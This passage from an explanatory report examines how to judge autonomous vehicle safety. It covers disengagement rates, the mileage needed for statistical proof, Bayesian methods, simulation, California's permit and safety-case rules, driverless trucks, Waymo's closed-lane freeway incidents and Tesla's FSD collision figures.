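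Individual takeovers are useful even without a rate. Schwall and colleagues explain that Waymo adds each disengagement to a library of scenarios and can test later software on it. This partly answers the objection about updates, because engineers can check that a new version handles the old cases before it goes on the road. These tests don't catch new faults in situations that nobody has recorded. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) applies the same idea to remotely driven cars, where a safety driver on board can override the remote driver with the pedals or the wheel.

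The objection about noise is much weaker when a developer replays every takeover, has the driving reviewed for missed failures and keeps its rules constant. Few published disengagement rates are backed by any of these steps. Even with all of them, the objection about updates remains, and only new miles driven with the new version can fully answer it.

### The 275 million miles

Since takeovers say little about deaths, a developer could instead drive until the record itself shows that the car is safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far that would be. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the number of death-free miles needed is:

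n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(R)

In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so R, the chance of driving a mile without a death, was 0.9999999891. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least this safe, they would have to drive n = 275 million miles without a death. For rates this small, n is roughly three divided by the benchmark rate, which is known as the zero-event rule. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. It equals about 13,750 streaks as long as Moss's 20,000 miles, all with the same software.

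That is the least demanding case because it assumes nobody dies. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the 2013 rate. The table repeats both calculations with 2024 rates. The overall rate comes from NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026).

| Benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed | Miles to measure the rate within 20% |
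|---|---|---|---|
| All roads, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| All roads, 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million | 8.1 billion |
| Rural roads, 2024 | 1.56 | 192 million | 6.2 billion |
| Urban roads, 2024 | 1.01 | 297 million | 9.5 billion |

The rural test is shorter only because people die more often on rural roads, which makes the standard easier to meet, and perhaps too easy. The rural rate covers every kind of rural road, so it is a poor benchmark for a car that will stay on interstates. It also includes crashes involving a driver over the alcohol limit, which account for 0.47 of the 1.56 deaths. Leaving them out lowers the rate to 1.09 and brings the test distance back to 275 million miles. Where seat belt use was known, half of the people killed in rural cars and light trucks were not wearing a belt.

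The benchmarks also change over time. Between 2015 and 2024, the rural death rate fell by 19% while the urban rate rose by 25%. NHTSA projects lower rates for 2025 in all ten of its regions, according to Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*.

Testing for less serious outcomes takes far fewer miles because they are more common. At the 2013 rates, a fleet could show that it injures people no more often than human drivers do by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. For reported crashes, the figure is 1.6 million miles. Kalra and Paddock consider these distances achievable but note that the figures also assume perfect performance, so a fleet that crashes a few times would need to drive more.

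RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues against keeping such cars off the road until someone has driven the 275 million miles, as some readers think the figure justifies. In its scenario, cars 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070.

The scenario assumes that someone knows the cars are 10% safer when they go on sale, which is hard to establish. The statistical test needs about 5 billion miles to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, and about 22 billion to show that it is 10% safer. The scenario is a good argument against demanding near-perfection from a car already known to be somewhat safer, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular car is safer.

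### Using what engineers already know

Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires fewer miles if engineers have good reasons for confidence before the road test begins. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the same cautious approach for disengagement rates. Applied to deaths, the method has four steps.

1. Engineers set a goal, such as a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They state how confident they are that the car already meets it, say 90%.
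2. The calculation assumes the worst about the other 10%, namely that the car is just barely worse than a human driver. A car like that is the hardest bad car to detect.
3. The starting odds that the car is good are therefore 9 to 1. Each death-free mile raises them slightly, because the bad car would have been a little more likely to kill someone.
4. At 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1. The miles must multiply the starting odds by 2.1, and that takes 69 million of them.

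If the engineers are only 10% confident beforehand, the odds start at 1 to 9 and must grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The method requires the same mileage as the RAND figure when prior confidence is about 49%. It needs far more miles if someone dies during the test. In two of the paper's examples, one with a single death and one with 43, it requires about 16 times as many miles as the ordinary test.

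Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% on simple backup systems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify with conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. That might be convincing on a city street, but stopping is itself a risk on a two-lane road with a soft shoulder and traffic at 55 mph, so a developer would have trouble justifying the same confidence there.

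The method also covers the last of the four premises, a move to new roads. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver there, and the company wants to make the same claim in a second city. If everyone is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no more miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million.

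The requirement can therefore be larger for the second city than for the first. Zhao and colleagues explain that the strong belief about meeting the goal applied only to the first city, so a weaker 80% belief replaces it for the second. A company that tested in suburbs and wants to operate on country roads would find even 80% hard to defend, because human drivers are 1.5 times as likely per mile to be involved in a death on country roads.

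### Crash rates from simulated traffic

Another approach is to test the software in simulation, where it can crash without a supervisor intervening. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that uses realistic traffic instead of a fixed list of test cases. In about 6,000 runs, the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as the average human driver.

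The module had perfect information about every vehicle and traffic light, so the test covered only its decisions. With real sensors in dust or glare, the rate would probably be worse. The result also depends on how the simulated people drive, and dangerous mistakes are too rare in ordinary traffic recordings to reliably estimate how often they happen.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) deals with that problem by adding human errors to the simulation, such as running a red light or cutting in too closely, each with its own probability. The researchers use studies of crash causes to estimate how much each error contributes to each type of crash, then adjust the probabilities until the simulated mix of crashes matches the real one. They repeat the adjustment several times because doubling an error's probability doesn't exactly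 double the crashes it causes.

To estimate a rate for rural roads, a simulation would have to reproduce the driver errors that cause rural crashes, such as oncoming drivers drifting across the centre line at 55 mph, rather than the cut-ins and red-light violations of city traffic.

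## What else is needed before the supervisor is removed

Replay and simulation can estimate crashes without a supervisor, but they miss many other problems with driverless operation. A car can block a road without hitting anything, or need remote staff to get it moving again. Regulators therefore ask for other evidence before they approve driverless operation. California's April 2026 rules list that evidence in detail. Later that year, Waymo had trouble on freeways despite its good record.

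### California's permit stages

California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment (the rules' term for a commercial service). A company has to drive a minimum distance at each testing stage. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the legal text of the deployment rules, gives the figures for heavy trucks and for permit changes.

| Automated test miles | Light vehicles | Heavy trucks |
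|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Without a driver | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| To change an existing deployment permit | 25,000 | 250,000 |

These distances are too short to prove much by themselves. At the 2013 US average of one reported crash per 526,000 miles, a car ten times as likely to crash as a human driver would still have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. A million truck miles is a stronger test, because a truck only twice as likely to crash as the average driver would have about four crashes in that distance and a 2% chance of none. But the mileage provision sets no maximum number of crashes and doesn't require the company to drive all the miles with one software version.

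Trucks also face a stricter rule about where and when they test. With a safety driver on board, they must drive "in all conditions" in which the system is meant to work. A company that plans to run trucks in fog therefore has to test them in fog, though the rule sets no minimum time.

The most useful change for long routes is that California now accepts truck miles driven in other states. Up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles at each stage can be out-of-state if the company submits the same reports for them, including collisions, hard braking and system failures. The old disengagement reports left out-of-state miles out.

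Covington, a law firm that advises vehicle makers, lists seven kinds of change that require a company to modify its permit, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. A company must also certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside their approved operating conditions. If a truck on a long route meets fog and its permit excludes fog, it has to stop, and nobody is on board to drive it out.

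### Events to count when nobody can take over

Each kind of evidence fills a different gap in a disengagement rate.

| Evidence | What it adds | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate against human drivers | A measure of harm that doesn't depend on a supervisor's nerves | City miles are weak evidence for country roads |
| Hard braking | Abrupt stops that nobody interrupted | A car that fails to brake when it should has a low count |
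| Stops that block the road | Failures that leave the car undamaged but endanger traffic | The count depends on how long a stop has to last and who ends it |
| Requests for remote help | Situations the software couldn't resolve alone | A car that misses its own mistake doesn't ask |
| Fallback tests | What happens when the system can no longer drive | Engineers test the faults they have thought of |
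| Safety case | The reasons for believing that the other evidence is enough | The developer writes it |

The crash rate is the most direct measure, and a large fleet now drives enough miles to estimate it. Waymo reports that its cars had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix up to December 2025, against 1.98 for human drivers there. Waymo's rate comes from about 40 crashes over 68.6 million miles. Allowing for chance, its true rate is probably between about 0.4 and 0.8, far below the human figure. No developer has driven nearly that many miles on gravel.

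Hard braking happens far more often than crashes, and the car can record it without relying on anyone's judgement. In Iowa, the van braked because it misidentified dust as an obstacle. A patient supervisor might have let it finish braking, and then there would have been no disengagement to count, but a deceleration sensor would have recorded the event if the braking was hard enough.

Companies applying to deploy a Level 4 system in California submit a year's data on miles, collisions, hard braking and immobilisations (vehicles getting stuck). For a Level 3 system, where a person in the driver's seat must respond to a request to take over, they report system failures instead of immobilisations. In its final reasons, the California DMV limits immobilisations to vehicles operating without a driver. It also explains that manual intervention means a person getting in and driving the vehicle away,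 or a remote driver supporting a vehicle that has no controls.

A remote driver steers the vehicle from somewhere else, while a remote assistant only advises it, for example on which side of a fallen branch to pass. If the assistant's advice gets the car moving again, the stop may not count as an immobilisation. Requests for help aren't on the list of application data, so a company could rely on remote advice every few miles without reporting the number of requests in its application.

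That number matters because requests can arrive all at once. Suppose 200 trucks travelling at 60 mph each ask for help once every 500 miles. The office receives 24 requests an hour, which at five minutes each is enough to keep two people constantly busy. If a snowstorm then stops 50 trucks within ten minutes, most of them will wait on the shoulder. Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

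Engineers have to test the fallback deliberately, because a good system rarely needs it on the road. On a closed track, they can disconnect a sensor or crash a computer at speed and see whether the vehicle stops safely. If it succeeds in all 60 of 60 trials, the rule for zero events gives an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate. The estimates from Google's 2015 report showed that even 5% may be too high. Showing that no more than one stop in 1,000 fails would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to the kinds of fault that the engineers created.

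### What a safety case has to argue

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, together with the evidence for it. California requires one at each permit stage. For deployment, the company has to describe its evidence in five areas:

- functional safety, which concerns broken parts and software faults;
- safety of the intended function, which concerns harm when nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't see through glare;
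- the safety of machine-learning components;
- cybersecurity;
- operational safety, which includes maintenance and remote staff.

A safety case might claim that the van never pulls out in front of fast traffic on a rural road. A car turning left onto a road with 55 mph traffic needs a 184-metre view, so the safety case would have to show that the sensors detect a car at that distance, that they still do so in dust, and that the van waits when they can't. The Ohio vans detected ordinary cars at about 50 metres, so a safety case for letting them turn without a supervisor would have failed the first requirement. Their disengagement rate did not show this, because the supervising drivers could see further than the lidar.

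The weakness of a safety case is that the company chooses both the argument and the evidence. The California DMV asks the company to describe how the evidence supports the case but doesn't require the evidence itself, which it says can be highly technical and voluminous. It also doesn't require the company to follow a single standard, because it doesn't think one exists for automated driving. The DMV can hire outside experts to review a case, and it can ask for more information. It must then find that driving the vehicle doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk," which the rules don't define, as Covington notes.

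Because the standard is undefined, the department can refuse an applicant who meets the mileage requirement but makes a weak argument. It also makes the decision hard for an outsider to check. Publishing the claims and the test results behind them, with trade secrets removed, would help more than another mileage threshold.

The California DMV expects companies to keep revising their safety cases as the system changes, and it dropped the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case. These revisions partly answer the objection that evidence about old software may not apply to an update, but only if the company reruns the tests whose results the update could have changed.

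### Trucks with nobody in the cab

Driverless trucks are the clearest test of long-distance driving without a supervisor, since most of their miles are on interstates. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Aurora, a self-driving truck developer, plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on US highways by 2030. Land Line is the magazine of an association of independent truckers that opposes looser rules for driverless trucks.

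Anyone judging such a fleet needs to know which routes it runs, in what weather, and what the company counts as support. Suppose a company hauls 1,000 loads. On 880 the trucks need no help, on 105 they need only remote advice, and on 15 somebody has to drive out to the truck. The company could report that 98.5% of its loads ran without support if it counts only visits to the truck, or 88% if it counts all help. Both percentages could rise if the company cancelled every load when rain was likely, so it should also publish the share of scheduled loads that it ran.

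Weather limits are harder to manage on a long route than in a city. A robotaxi company can call its cars back when a storm approaches, but a truck 300 miles into a trip has to park somewhere. The dispatcher therefore needs a forecast for each hour of the trip and a list of places where the truck can wait.

To stop safely on a remote shoulder after a fault, a truck needs steering and sensing as well as brakes. At 70 mph, a truck slowing at a gentle 1.5 metres per second squared needs about 326 metres to stop. A tractor-trailer is about 2.6 metres wide, so on a three-metre shoulder it has 40 centimetres to spare if it stops perfectly straight. On a two-lane road with a soft verge, it may have to keep going until it finds a turnout. If turnouts are two miles apart and the truck slows to 45 mph, the fallback system has to steer for up to two minutes and 40 seconds with whatever sensors still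 work.

After stopping, the truck has to warn other drivers. Federal rules normally require the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning triangles or similar devices within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the furthest device goes about 60 metres behind the truck, or further back if a hill or curve hides the truck. A truck with nobody on board can't set these out. Land Line reports that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, has granted an exemption that lets operators of Level 4 trucks use warning beacons on the cab instead.

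A beacon on the truck lights up immediately, and nobody has to walk along a dark shoulder to place it. On a straight road, it may well be the better warning. If the truck has stopped just past a crest, an approaching driver may not see the beacon until they can see the truck, whereas a triangle placed before the crest warns them earlier. A company could program the fallback to avoid stopping just beyond crests and bends, which requires a map of places to stop.

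The truck also needs a phone signal. California requires companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds over a two-way link, and to tell their vehicles to leave a closed emergency area within two minutes of a request. A company can do neither if its truck has stopped in a valley without coverage, so the safety case should include the recovery time for the most remote point on the route.

California's truck rules may not survive in their present form. The Teamsters (2026), a union that represents truck drivers, sued the department in August. The union cites a poll in which four in five California voters supported requiring a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Its members' jobs are at stake as well as road safety, but a driver also has practical uses, such as placing warning triangles and judging whether the shoulder will hold the truck.

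### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo began driverless freeway service in 2025. By November 2026 its cars had entered closed lanes or construction zones at least 24 times in eight months. The dates below come from Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

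| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. |
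| 1 October to 6 November | Cars entered closed lanes eight times. Waymo then narrowed its operating conditions to meet fewer closures. |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes. |
| 11 November | California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |
| 19 November | Waymo filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. |

Waymo said in the earlier recall that its software had failed to recognise construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update was supposed to fix both problems and make the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. The entries into construction zones that began in October show that these changes weren't enough.

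The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report, quotes the department as dating an entry by three cars to 5 November, while the recall lists three entries on 9 November. These may be separate events, in which case the 5 November entry belongs among the eight.

Waymo stresses that the 11 autumn entries caused no collisions or injuries. This is only partly reassuring, because zero collisions in 11 entries is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision probability as high as 24% per entry. The California DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because workers and equipment were in the zones, and noted that the November entries followed both an earlier restriction and the fixes made after May. The DMV has the better argument, because it should not take an injury to show that a repair has failed.

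Waymo's crash record doesn't contradict any of this. Rivers mentions the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) calculates from federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Land Line reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November, but that count mostly reflects how many cars Waymo runs and how far they drive. None of these figures include entries into closed lanes that didn't result in a collision.

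An overall disengagement rate couldn't have shown the problem either. Waymo's reported total for its supervised cars in California doesn't show how many lane closures they met or whether a driver had to take over at any of them. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles with 50 takeovers, then meets ten lane closures and needs a takeover at five. Its average falls only from 20,000 miles per disengagement to about 18,200, even though the fleet failed at half the closures. The rate per closure would show the fault, as takeovers per encounter did for buggies and farm machinery in Iowa.

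The 13 spring entries also fell on only three dates, with seven on 18 May. Cars with the same software that meet the same row of cones are likely to make the same mistake, so there were fewer separate situations than entries. The filing gives neither the freeway miles nor the number of closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate.

As an interim remedy, Waymo has taken its driverless cars off freeways nationwide. CBS News reports that the company will keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The California DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Takeovers at closures would be good evidence for that decision, but the new monthly failure reports may not include them. The DMV should ask for a record of every such takeover and the number of closures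 the cars met.

Two other Waymo recalls suggest that its cars have weak points besides lane closures outside ordinary city driving. Waymo's May filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), says that on higher-speed roads its cars may slow for a flooded lane but not stop. A country road that dips through a creek presents the same danger. The other recall, filed on the same day as the one for closed lanes, concerns people directing traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Flaggers often direct traffic this way at rural roadworks, where one lane serves both directions.

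### Tesla's collision figures

Tesla has far more miles than Waymo, but a person supervised them. In October 2026 it reported 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles driven with FSD (Supervised) in North America over twelve months, or one every 6 million miles. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint. Tesla Mag, a French site that covers the company, gives the comparisons that Tesla published:

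| Who or what was driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| FSD with a supervising driver | 6,006,200 |
| A person in a Tesla with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| A person in a Tesla without them | 845,915 |
| Average US driver, Tesla's estimate | 660,164 |

With so many collisions, chance affects the first figure by only about 5% either way. Tesla's counting rule is also stricter than it could have been. Regardless of fault, a collision counts against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver had since taken over. The rule still misses some crashes. If a driver took over six seconds before a crash at 55 mph, about 148 metres from the impact, Tesla would count that crash as manual driving.

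Tesla reports that cars on FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than the average US driver. But manually driven Teslas with active safety features already do three times better than that average. Comparing FSD with those Teslas is fairer, because the cars and owners are similar, and it leaves FSD with a threefold advantage. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the software's effect, because owners decide when to use it. If they switch it off in snow, as David Moss did in Wisconsin, the worst miles are counted as manual driving.

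The larger problem is that all 9.48 billion miles had a supervising driver who could prevent a collision. In the formula that connects takeovers to crashes, Tesla's figure covers only the crashes that happened despite the driver. Calculating the crash rate without a driver also requires the crashes that drivers prevented, which Tesla hasn't published. The table adds three invented values for the prevented crashes to Tesla's rate, and leaves out any crashes that a fallback would avoid.

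| If drivers prevented one major collision every | Miles per major collision without a driver |
|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 3,750,000 |
| 1 million miles | 857,000 |
| 100,000 miles | 98,000 |

Under the first assumption, an unsupervised car would crash less often than a person driving a Tesla. Under the second, it would crash more often than that person but less often than the average driver. Under the third, it would crash almost seven times as often as the average driver. Tesla's figures are consistent with all three assumptions, but the company could narrow the range by replaying a random sample of takeovers in simulation.

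Tesla also gives relatively little information by type of road. It reports that cars on FSD have six times fewer collisions away from highways than the US average, and that 6.6 billion of the 16.7 billion miles driven on FSD since its launch were in cities. The drop from nine times fewer overall to six away from highways could come entirely from the mix of roads. Suppose people have a major collision every 500,000 miles on streets and every 2 million on highways, and drive a quarter of their miles on highways. If FSD's collision rate were exactly six times lower on both kinds of road, but it did 60% of its miles on highways, its overall rate would be almost nine times lower than theirs.

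Neither figure separates out rural roads, and the off-highway ratio could combine gravel lanes with city streets. Tesla has enough data to report rural roads separately. If only 1% of last year's FSD miles were on unmarked country roads, that would be 95 million miles. At the average rate, FSD would have had about 16 major collisions on those roads, enough to tell whether it crashes there twice as often as elsewhere.
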